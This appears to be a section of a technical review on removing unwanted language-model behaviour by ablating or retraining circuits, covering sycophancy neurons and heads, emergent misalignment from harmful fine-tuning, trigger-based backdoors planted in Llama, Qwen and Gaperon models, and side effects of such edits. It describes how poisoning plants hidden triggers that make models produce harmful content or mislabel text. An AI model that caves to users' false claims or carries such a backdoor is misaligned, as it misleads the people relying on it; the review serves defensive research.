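Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, reduce sycophancy to the first token of the reply. If a user writes "The capital of France is London, right?", a reply that begins with "No" will usually correct the mistake, and one that begins with "Yes" will usually accept it. They run the model on each prompt twice, once with a false claim and once with a true one, and score every neuron in the MLP blocks:

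score of a neuron = change in its activation × its push towards "No" per unit of activation

If a neuron's activation rises from 1 to 4 when the claim is false, and each unit of activation adds 0.02 to the model's preference for "No", the neuron's score is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. The method is fast because it needs no gradients, but it counts only a neuron's direct effect on the final output, not its effect through later heads and MLP blocks. The researchers ablate the highest-scoring neurons by setting their output weights to zero.

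In a longer test of the edit, the model first answers a factual question correctly, then the user asks "Are you sure?" and proposes a wrong answer. Qwen3.5-2B gave way on 11 of 30 questions (36.7%). With 20 of its roughly 147,000 neurons ablated, it gave way on none, though with only 30 questions the true rate could be as high as 10%. The larger Qwen3-4B gave way on 60% of questions before the edit and on 16.7% with 50 neurons ablated.

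The same neurons also help the model correct its users. On 200 prompts containing common misconceptions, ablating 10 neurons cut the smaller model's correction rate from 51.5% to zero. Liu, Li and Wu think the neurons make the model second-guess what it has just read, which leads it to correct a user's false claim but also to apologise when a user challenges its own correct answer. The edit therefore makes the model stand by its answers but also stops it from correcting users' mistakes.

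The ablated model does not lose its knowledge. When asked about London, it began by agreeing, then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. The neurons seem to control how a reply opens more than what the model knows.

Doubling the activations of 10 neurons instead raised the correction rate, from 52% to 88% in the 2B model and from 49% to 63% in Qwen3-4B. If the second-guessing explanation is right, this should also make the models apologise more often for correct answers, but the amplification results cover only prompts that contain a false claim.

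As with the edges in GPT-2, testing the neurons one at a time would have understated their importance. Ablating one neuron changed one of 16 replies and ablating another changed two, but ablating both together changed five.

### Different challenges use different heads

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) retrained only the components behind sycophancy in Llama-2 and Mistral models, a method they called pinpoint tuning. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Llama-2-13B wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.9% of questions and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 81%. They replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt in which the user accepted the answer, and found that about 4% of heads had a notable effect. Mean-ablating these heads cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%. The model could still have changed correct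 answers without apologising, so this figure alone does not show that it kept them.

Training only those heads reduced sycophancy about as much as full fine-tuning, or more, and preserved most of the arithmetic and programming ability that full fine-tuning damaged.

An attention head can contribute to sycophancy because it carries the user's opinion or because it delivers the model's answer, and ablating an answer head would harm honest answers too. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a control to separate these two roles. In one version of a multiple-choice question, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", although B is wrong. In the other, the user gives no opinion, but the researchers swap the labels so that B is correct. The model's answer changes to B in both versions, but only the first involves an opinion.

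In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion starts to reach the last token's vector at about layer 12, while the model doesn't start retrieving an answer until layer 17. Ablating a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on questions that didn't include an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

The same heads carried the opinion in questions without answer labels. But when the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. An edit that works on one kind of challenge may therefore not work on the other. Pinpoint tuning targeted a challenge that proposes no alternative, while Liu, Li and Wu tested one that does. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) tested 96 heads on three kinds of sycophancy and found 26 that were selective for one kind and none that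 were selective for either of the other two.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports a different experiment, which ablates every attention head and then restores a few that are involved in both sycophancy and lying. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring 2 of 208 heads brought sycophancy back to its usual 32%. In Phi-4, restoring one head raised it to 41%, although the intact model is sycophantic only 1% of the time. Like a faithfulness check, the experiment tests which heads are sufficient for sycophancy, so it does not show which heads to ablate to remove it.

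### Emergent misalignment in three fine-tuned models

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. An AI judge classified 27% to 35% of the models' answers to questions outside those subjects as coherent but misaligned.

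No single token marks an answer as misaligned, so they traced a direction in the residual stream instead. They computed this direction from 50 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, by averaging the activations over all the tokens of each answer and subtracting the aligned average from the misaligned one.

They then copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this turned the activations at layer 23 towards the direction. The direction may not represent misalignment alone, since the two sets of answers may also differ in style or content.

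Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If each top five were drawn at random from the 368 heads tested, the expected number of heads in all three lists would be about 0.001, so chance clearly doesn't explain the overlap. But the overlap is less surprising because the models started from the same weights and the researchers used the same answer pairs for all three.

To test the heads, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five with the original model's outputs on the same text. As a matched control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to nine questions, with 16 answers per question.

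| Fine-tuned on | No edit | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every model, intervening on the chosen heads reduced misalignment more than intervening on any of the ten random sets, and the answers did not become less coherent. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters, although in the medical model random heads produced a drop a third as large. Between 11% and 23% of answers were still misaligned, so these heads are not the whole cause.

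Using this edit as a remedy requires running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one, and anyone who has the original could go back to using it instead. Haseeb and Tahir also zero-ablated the heads, which does not require the original model. This made the models favour the misaligned answers less, and the effects were much larger than those of ablating one random set of heads. However, they measured only the probability the models assigned to prewritten answers.

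To test whether the three shared heads do the same job in each model, they moved the heads' outputs from one model into another and used a similar measure to calculate how much of the receiving model's own effect this restored. For example, the finance model's average preference for misaligned answers was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's heads and −0.037 with the medical model's heads. The medical heads therefore restored 0.070 of the 0.120 difference, or 58%. When the restored share was calculated for each question and then averaged, it ranged from 59% to 119% across the six pairings. The heads are partly interchangeable by this measure, but the experiment did not test whether moving them produces misaligned answers in generated text.

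A fourth copy, trained on good medical advice, was a benign control. Replacing the same heads as in the medical edit changed its preference only from −0.151 to −0.147. On 30 mathematics questions, the edits changed each model's score by at most one question, but a test this small is only weak evidence that the edits are specific.

### Cutting out a backdoor with a known trigger

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning. A nonsense phrase made the models refuse, the letters "cf" made them produce harmful content, and rewriting a news article as poetry made them mislabel it.

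They then trained two masks over the outputs of the models' weight matrices, one to leave a model that behaves normally with or without the trigger, and the other to isolate a small circuit that produces the backdoor response by itself. Training needed only 100 examples, but it used triggered prompts, so a defender would have to know the trigger already.

The table gives percentages before and after the first mask removes its units. Attack success is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's response, and "other data" is a dataset not used to plant the backdoor.

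| Model and backdoor | Units removed | Attack success | Attack success, other data | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42 | 100 → 0.0 | 100 → 0.4 | 72.5 → 72.0 | 68.8 → 67.2 |
| Llama, harmful content | 0.13 | 90.6 → 5.5 | 96.1 → 5.5 | 72.6 → 70.9 | 69.4 → 67.9 |
| Llama, mislabelling | 0.14 | 100 → 15.2 | 100 → 30.1 | 73.8 → 73.3 | 69.7 → 66.4 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18 | 98.8 → 1.2 | 99.6 → 5.5 | 80.3 → 86.3 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
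| Qwen, harmful content | 0.13 | 85.6 → 6.3 | 89.5 → 6.3 | 86.1 → 82.8 | 76.1 → 74.6 |
| Qwen, mislabelling | 0.08 | 100 → 10.9 | 100 → 6.6 | 88.9 → 86.5 | 77.2 → 76.3 |

The edits removed most of each backdoor but worked least well on the poetry trigger in Llama. The Llama refusal edit kept over 99% of the model's GSM8K score but only 97.7% of its MMLU score, although Yu and colleagues report that it kept over 99% of general ability. MMLU scores fell in five of the six cases, by up to 3.3 points.

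On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the Llama refusal model's overlap with the reference answers also fell, from 80.2% to 72.1%. The Llama mislabelling model still scored 100% on unaltered articles from the data used to plant its backdoor.

Low attack success can come from a broken model, as with the near-zero toxicity scores. Without the technique that keeps mask values at exactly 0 or 1 during training, attack success and GSM8K accuracy both fell to zero.

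Yu and colleagues treat the units they removed as the backdoor circuit, but their figures suggest that those units are almost entirely separate from the circuit that can produce the backdoor response by itself. For Llama's refusal backdoor, that circuit contains about 1.7% of the units, and its overlap with the cleaned model is also 1.70%, so removing 0.42% of the units left nearly all of it in place. Yu and colleagues take the small overlap with the cleaned model as a sign that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities, but the overlap is small only because the circuit is small.

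Fine-tuning on clean data worked just as well against the refusal backdoor, cutting attack success to zero whether it updated only the circuit or used LoRA. GSM8K scores were also almost the same, at 68.4% for the circuit and 68.8% for LoRA in Llama, and 81.8% and 82.3% in Qwen. Restricting training to the circuit therefore had no clear benefit beyond changing fewer of the original weights. Ablation gave higher GSM8K scores than either method, with 72.0% in Llama and 86.3% in Qwen.

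Retraining attention heads can work less well. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025), aligning suspicious heads with safe ones made attacks less successful but hurt the model's performance on its normal task. Fine-tuning the two groups of heads at different learning rates, without aligning them, preserved that performance but barely weakened the backdoor.

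### When the defender does not know the trigger

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu et al., 2026) describes a way to edit SAE features without knowing the trigger. The researchers first studied how features respond in clean and poisoned models. In Gemma-2-9B, one feature has an average strength of 14.1 when the poisoned model sees the trigger and 0.5 or less otherwise, so it could probably be deleted safely. Another has a strength of 26 to 29 in ordinary use and 52.9 when the backdoor is active, so deleting it would also remove something the model normally uses.

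They therefore clamp each suspicious feature to its value in a reference model, so the second feature would return to about 27 instead of zero. They identify suspicious features by looking for those whose activations on incoming prompts differ most from their activations on a small set of clean prompts.

In a dirty-label backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to training examples and changes their labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label. In tests of both, clean-label backdoors relied more on features the model also uses normally (23 to 26 of the 60 most important features, compared with 9 to 13 for dirty-label backdoors).

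The table compares clamping with four existing defences on Llama-3.1-8B, averaging attack success over three datasets and three triggers. Without a defence, 15 of the 18 attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

| Defence | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| Clamping to the pretrained model | 5.6% | 7.1% |
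| Clamping to a clean fine-tuned model | 3.5% | 5.1% |

Clamping is the only defence here that works well against both attacks. Across the three models in the study, clamping to the pretrained model lowered accuracy on clean inputs by up to 3.4 points, while clamping to the fine-tuned reference left it almost unchanged. These figures cover only the task each model was fine-tuned for, not its general ability.

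The comparison probably overstates how well clamping works, because Zeng and colleagues report the lowest attack success they reached with little loss of accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure attack success, so cannot pick the best setting this way. The stronger version also needs a clean fine-tuned model, which the defender could use instead. Zeng and colleagues present clamping mainly as a test of what the features do, not as a defence ready for deployment.

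### Triggers planted during pre-training

An attacker could also plant a backdoor earlier, in the text used for pre-training. Gaperon, a family of French–English models, has a harmless backdoor that was deliberately planted this way. Three Latin words make the models switch from English to French, and another trigger makes them switch to German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten heads most important for each trigger with the ten most important for recognising the language of ordinary text. Three to six heads were in both lists, depending on the model and language. The researchers warn that ablating these shared heads could damage general ability. In their test, ablating them made German continuations harder to predict than ablating random heads did, but for French there was no significant difference in the 8B and 24B models.

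The French trigger has no dominant head to remove. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 8B model, no early head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%. By contrast, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in critical layers reduced the success of other backdoors by 38% to 60%. The French trigger's signal is also hard to detect, because in many middle and later layers, a classifier trained to recognise French from the activations labels the triggered text as English.

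The one place left to cut is the vector of the last token, which holds the trigger's whole signal by the final layers. Replacing that vector with one from a prompt without the trigger removed about 95% of the shift towards French at each layer tested. But the model also uses this vector to predict the next word, so corrupting it can turn the output into nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure how much ordinary French the model would lose.

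## What else does the model lose when a circuit is ablated?

Ablating a circuit disables its nodes or edges on every prompt, including those that don't trigger the unwanted behaviour. If other tasks depend on the same parts, the model gets worse at those tasks. Most of the experiments described so far measured such losses with a few standard benchmarks, like MMLU and GSM8K. More detailed measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest these benchmarks can miss a lot of damage.

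### Why side effects are likely

Many transformer components take part in several unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani looked at one attention head in layer 15 of Llama-3.2-3B. When the model is about to answer an addition problem, the head gives 34% of its attention to the digits. In the "Mary and John" task, it gives 47% of its attention to the names. The head seems to fetch whatever the current task needs, so removing it to stop one behaviour would probably weaken others.

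Superposition causes a similar problem inside a single component. A model represents more features than it has numbers to store them in, so the features overlap. For example, two numbers can hold three features if the features point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Setting the first number to zero deletes the first feature but also weakens the other two by a quarter.

Unwanted behaviours can share components with useful abilities. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. This helps a model learn from examples in its prompt, but it can also make the model repeat phrases over and over. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), ablating the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetition but made the model worse at learning from examples.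 Ablating more heads brought some of the repetition back. Ablating a group of repetition-related neurons in the middle layers reduced repetition with little loss.

A few neurons are critical to almost everything a model does. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling any one of them does little, while disabling the whole set makes the model collapse. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), disabling random neurons from the same kinds of weight matrix did only limited damage. Someone editing the model who tests neurons one at a time could therefore include several critical ones in a circuit without noticing.

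### Why benchmark averages can miss the damage

An average benchmark score can hide a large loss in one subject. If an edit cuts a model's accuracy from 80% to 40% on one of 50 equally large subjects, the overall score falls by only 0.8 points. The edit may also damage abilities that the benchmark doesn't test.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured such losses for steering methods that make models refuse harmful requests. For each harmful prompt, they had a language model write ten similar but harmless prompts, five that kept the original's structure and five that reused its alarming words. One method, which steers only when a prompt's activations match a certain pattern, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score only from 68.28% to 68.21%, but the share of these harmless prompts that the model answered rather than refused fell from 97.1% to 70.8%.

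A model can also lose general ability while its behaviour on neighbouring inputs changes little. Another steering method lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score by 10.3 points, but the model still answered 95.8% of the harmless neighbours, compared with 99.2% before. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) reports a more extreme case. After 1,000 sequential factual edits, MMLU accuracy fell to chance in three of five combinations of model and editing method. Yet every edit counted as successful, and the usual check on neighbouring facts showed nothing wrong. Editors therefore need to test both general ability and behaviour on neighbouring inputs.

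Multiple-choice tests also hide some damage. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), researchers deleted half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it the same questions in two formats. Relative to the accuracy each format had to lose, the drop was 0.21 when the model had to write the answer and 0.05 when it chose from four options. The right answer had often slipped from the model's first choice to its third or fourth, so the model wrote something else but still ranked the right answer above the three wrong options. Deleting half the weights is a far bigger change than any circuit edit in this report, so the gap may differ in size after a smaller edit, but multiple-choice tests could still miss this kind of damage.

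### Measuring how specific a circuit is

Li and Subramani tested whether ablating a task's circuit harms that task more than ablating another task's circuit does. They studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, plus Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the "Mary and John" task, questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

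They scored every node on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. A task's circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of its per-example circuits. They represented the model as a graph of attention heads and MLP blocks, and also as a graph of single neurons inside the MLP blocks. They used two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total importance from layer to layer. Then they zero-ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

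Their measure of specificity is

specificity gap = drop on a task when its own circuit is ablated − average drop on that task when each other task's circuit is ablated

Suppose a model gets 96% of additions right. Ablating the addition circuit leaves 20%, a drop of 76 points. Ablating the other five circuits, one at a time, lowers addition accuracy by 72, 78, 66, 74 and 70 points, an average of 72, so the specificity gap is only 4 points. If ablating the same number and kind of random nodes left accuracy at 80%, the addition circuit's necessity would still be about 0.6. A circuit can therefore be far more important to addition than random nodes are, but hardly more important than another task's circuit.

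In the table below, recurrence is the share of one example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, given as a median over models and tasks. The other columns are means, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Nodes | Search method | Recurrence | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
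| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

For circuits of heads and MLP blocks found with EAP-IG, it made almost no difference which task's circuit was ablated. The difference was slightly larger under RelP, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron circuits were far more task-specific under both methods. Mean ablation and zero ablation gave broadly similar results.

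The components of the larger circuits explain much of this result. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition contains 24 of them and no attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks. Any task is unlikely to survive such an ablation.

This also creates a problem for the matched control. Only two MLP blocks lie outside Gemma's addition circuit, so no control can match its mix of component types. Part of the necessity of 0.56 may therefore come from comparing ablated MLP blocks with ablated heads. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem because it compares circuits only with each other.

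Li and Subramani's circuits are also much larger than most edits meant to remove a behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir, for instance, replaced five heads to reduce emergent misalignment. But even when Li and Subramani used the top 5% of nodes instead of 10%, most of their circuits of heads and MLP blocks were still unspecific. The addition circuit became specific in most models only at 1%, which is about seven nodes in Llama-3.2-3B.

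### The shared core and the rest

If two circuits overlap, an editor might hope to ablate only the part that belongs to the unwanted behaviour. Li and Subramani tested this using only the nodes that appeared in every example's circuit. They split each pair of circuits into a shared core and the parts unique to each circuit, then ablated each part separately.

Ablating the shared core caused the largest drop on every task except addition. Ablating the parts exclusive to one task usually harmed performance on other tasks at least as much as on that task. In the logic, colour and "Mary and John" tasks, it also had little more effect than ablating random nodes. For addition, ablating the exclusive part removed 95% of the model's accuracy on that task, but also 25% of its accuracy on other tasks. Subtracting one circuit from another can therefore sometimes isolate a mechanism, but it failed to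 do so for most of these tasks.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 nodes belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, including the one in layer 15 that reads digits and names, and another that gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence that this shared core does general-purpose work, though they did not examine what the MLP blocks compute.

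### Coarse circuits and fine circuits

A circuit of heads and MLP blocks is stable from one example to the next, but ablating it to remove a behaviour is likely to damage unrelated tasks. A circuit of neurons is more specific, but few of the neurons that matter for one example matter for most of the others, so an edit that covers only the recurring neurons may not remove the behaviour on new prompts.

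Despite the low recurrence of 3.9%, a neuron edit can still affect accuracy on new examples. Li and Subramani measured this and found that the recurring neurons had an average necessity of about 0.5. The "Mary and John" task is the exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

A preliminary experiment with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B suggests why. For the same task, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, and deleting them left accuracy at 100%. Deleting the top features of each individual example instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name more than 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. An editor who searches for a circuit using prompts that share a template could therefore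 delete features that represent the template instead of those that produce the behaviour.

Features did not otherwise resolve the dilemma. On average, 17.3% of an example's feature circuit recurred, compared with 9.4% of its neuron circuit in the same model, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. However, the feature circuits used about a tenth as many units (226 against 2,242 on average), so a person would have far fewer to inspect.

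Ablating even these more specific circuits greatly reduced accuracy on other tasks. Ablating a task's own feature or neuron circuit removed all of Gemma's accuracy on addition, and 55% to 72% of its accuracy on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's circuit still removed 26% to 31% of its accuracy on the same four tasks. Ablation can therefore cause losses that no developer would accept even when the specificity gap is large, so studies should report the raw drops alongside the gap.

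Larger models may be easier to edit at the level of neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They ablated the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task and measured accuracy on every other task. The figures are average drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

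| Neurons important for | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Ablation did much more damage to related tasks than to distant ones, which lost little. About two-thirds of the pairs behind the overall figure of 25.9 come from formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and computer code, so the figure is less typical of other kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues ablated a much smaller share of the model than Li and Subramani's component circuits cover, which must account for some of the contrast. They also found that GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, separates language from reasoning but not one kind of reasoning from another. Side effects measured in GPT-2 may therefore be a poor guide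 to those in more capable models.

### When the search method matters more than the task

Li and Subramani also compared the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of nodes the two circuits share by the number that appear in either one. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. If every circuit had 100 nodes, the two methods' circuits for the same task would share about 37 nodes, and EAP-IG's circuits for the two tasks would share about 72.

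In the Gemma models, the two methods' circuits overlap little partly because EAP-IG selects almost only MLP blocks, whereas attention heads make up 38% to 81% of the RelP circuits. The methods may still have found the same mechanism, since Makou and colleagues showed that circuits with different edges can do the same job. The low overlap matters for side effects, though, because the damage depends on which components the editor removes. RelP's component-level circuits were barely more necessary than their random controls, so some of the disagreement may come from RelP selecting poorly at this level.

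### Do these results apply to removing unwanted behaviour?

One reply is that ablating whole nodes is needlessly crude, because it also cuts edges unrelated to the behaviour. Makou and colleagues provide indirect support for this view. They tested circuits for a copying task by keeping either only the circuit's edges or every edge that leaves one of its source nodes. The extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit's nodes must send a lot of useful information through edges outside the circuit. The small loss on web text from Li and colleagues' 12-edge edit is also consistent with this view.

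But this is only a reason to expect less damage from cutting edges. Makou and colleagues did not measure how ablating one task's circuit affects other tasks, and Li and Subramani calculated the specificity gap only for nodes. A single edge can also carry several features in superposition, and cutting it removes them all.

Adjusting weights can in principle do less damage than ablation, because training can preserve whatever the retain set covers, but the effects can still spread well beyond the target. Kasliwal and colleagues' crime edit, for example, also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse every legal request in one test.

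One could also reply that Li and Subramani studied abilities rather than unwanted behaviours. To add two numbers, the model must read the digits, calculate and produce the right token, and damage at any stage lowers accuracy. An unwanted behaviour might depend on a small contribution late in the computation, which an editor could remove while leaving the rest intact. Their tasks also call for short answers rather than longer text.

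This is a good reason not to use a gap of 0.7 points to predict the gap for toxicity or sycophancy. Removing an unwanted behaviour may still damage others, since induction heads contribute to both unwanted repetition and learning from examples. The specificity gap for an unwanted habit is unknown until someone ablates its circuit alongside the circuits of other behaviours.

### What a side-effect test should contain

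Testing should start with nearby tasks, because they are the most likely to suffer. For an edit to a model's arithmetic, Han and colleagues' results suggest testing logic and computer code as well as other kinds of arithmetic. For an edit that makes a model refuse harmful requests, the test should include harmless requests with the same wording or structure.

The test should also cover situations in which the ablated components do something useful. For example, ablating the sycophancy neurons found by Liu, Li and Wu made a model stand by its correct answers but also stopped it from correcting users' mistakes, a loss that a test of sycophancy alone would miss. An editor can't always guess these uses, so a broad screen helps too. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) offer a template in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three language models towards one behaviour at a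 time and had another model rate the replies for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Some of these effects were hard to predict. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in their effects on each other. If circuits behave similarly, measuring how much two of them overlap will not replace ablating one and testing the other behaviour. However, the screen takes a lot of compute, at about 128,000 generated replies per model.

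Tests need to include long answers because small errors accumulate and a damaged model may take longer to reach the same answer. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that a pruned model lost only 1.9 points on GSM8K but 14.0 on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Even on GSM8K, its average reasoning grew from 386 to 799 tokens, an increase that accuracy scores don't measure.

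Reading a model's wrong answers can also show what kind of ability has suffered. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), researchers removed layers from a Qwen model, retrained it, and examined 100 of its wrong answers to GSM8K problems. Of these, 23 were pure calculation errors, up from 14 of 100 before pruning, while the number of logic errors barely changed. Removing layers, like deleting the weights in Qwen3-8B, changes a model more than a circuit edit does, so both results are mainly useful for choosing what to test.

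The loss from each ablation needs to be compared with the loss from ablating a matched control. For features, matching the number and kind of components may not be enough, because deleting a rarely active feature does nothing on most prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore uses 20 random sets of features that activate about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, deleting the chosen features lowered accuracy more than deleting a random set did on average.

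Editors should also ablate circuits found for unrelated behaviours, because a random control cannot show whether a circuit is specific to the unwanted behaviour or important to the model's behaviour in general. If ablating a circuit for subject–verb agreement reduces insults as much as ablating the supposed toxicity circuit, the edit probably works by damaging the model as a whole.

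## How can parts that serve wanted and unwanted behaviour be kept apart?

Circuits for different behaviours overlap, so removing one can damage the others. Before editing, a developer can sort the components by the behaviour they serve and make smaller changes, if any, to those that wanted behaviour depends on. Alternatively, the developer can train the model so that the unwanted behaviour depends on a few parts that do little else. Sorting works on any trained model, but the training methods usually must be used while the model is learning the behaviour.

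### Sorting components with logic gates

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is an unlearning method, designed to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge or behaviour. It comes from the team that described AND and OR gates in circuits, and it uses those gates to separate the parts that serve wanted behaviour from those that serve unwanted behaviour.

CLUE first finds two circuits, one for the forget set and one for the retain set. It then classifies how the inputs to each node combine, as an AND, OR or ADDER gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs and an OR gate needs only one. In an ADDER gate, every input contributes a share, so removing one of two equal inputs halves the signal. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates.

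Next, CLUE writes each circuit as a logical formula in which every neuron has the value 1 (leave it alone) or 0 (edit it). Chen and colleagues use "neuron" loosely here, since the nodes they describe are MLP blocks and the query, key and value parts of attention heads. Two-valued logic cannot express a partial sum, so CLUE simplifies the ADDER gates. In the forget circuit it treats them as OR gates, which means that every input has to go. In the retain circuit it treats them as AND gates, which means that every input has to stay. The full requirement is

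output of forget circuit = 0, and output of retain circuit = 1

A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for an assignment with the fewest possible contradictions.

Suppose either part A or part B is enough to produce the unwanted behaviour, while the wanted behaviour needs both B and C. Stopping the unwanted behaviour then requires turning off both A and B, which also stops the wanted behaviour.

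| Neuron | To stop the unwanted behaviour | To keep the wanted behaviour | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Either | Forget |
| B | 0 | 1 | Conflict |
| C | Either | 1 | Retain |

The type of gate matters as much as the overlap. If the unwanted behaviour needed A AND B instead, editing A would be enough to stop it. B could keep the value 1, so the two circuits would not conflict even though both contain B.

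CLUE leaves the retain neurons unchanged. It trains the forget neurons for one pass through the data using only the forget loss, then trains the conflict neurons for five passes using both losses.

### What CLUE preserved and what it lost

Chen and colleagues tested CLUE on three forget sets. Two come from WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The third, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains inappropriate prompts that can draw out toxic answers. They paired each forget set with each of four retain tasks: working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande), judging sentiment, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and evaluating logical expressions. They used Zephyr-7B for WMDP and Llama-2-7B for PKU-SafeRLHF.

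They compared CLUE with three methods that train every weight and four that first localise the weights to train. The table gives averages over the 12 pairings. Forget efficacy is 100% minus accuracy on the forget set. PO (preference optimisation) trains all the weights so that the model gives replies such as "I don't know", using the same forget loss as CLUE. DEPN and WAGLE are the strongest of the four localising methods.

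| Method | Parameters changed | Forget efficacy | Retain task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 36.5% | 69.5% | 63.7% |
| PO | 100% | 64.0% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| DEPN | 77% | 65.6% | 59.9% | 42.6% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 65.5% | 62.8% | 42.8% |
| CLUE | 56% | 67.9% | 76.4% | 45.0% |

CLUE has the best average in every column, and its largest lead is on the retain task. But it changed more than half of the parameters, and accuracy on other tasks fell by almost 19 points. It protected the retain task, for which it had a circuit, much better than the other tasks.

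Even the retain score should be interpreted cautiously, because CLUE trains on the retain task. With Winogrande as the retain task and the cybersecurity forget set, accuracy on the retain test rose from 72.9% to 99.2%, but the same edited model scored 61.0% on Winogrande in the broader evaluation. The two tests probably present the questions differently, so the model may have learned one format very well without keeping the general skill.

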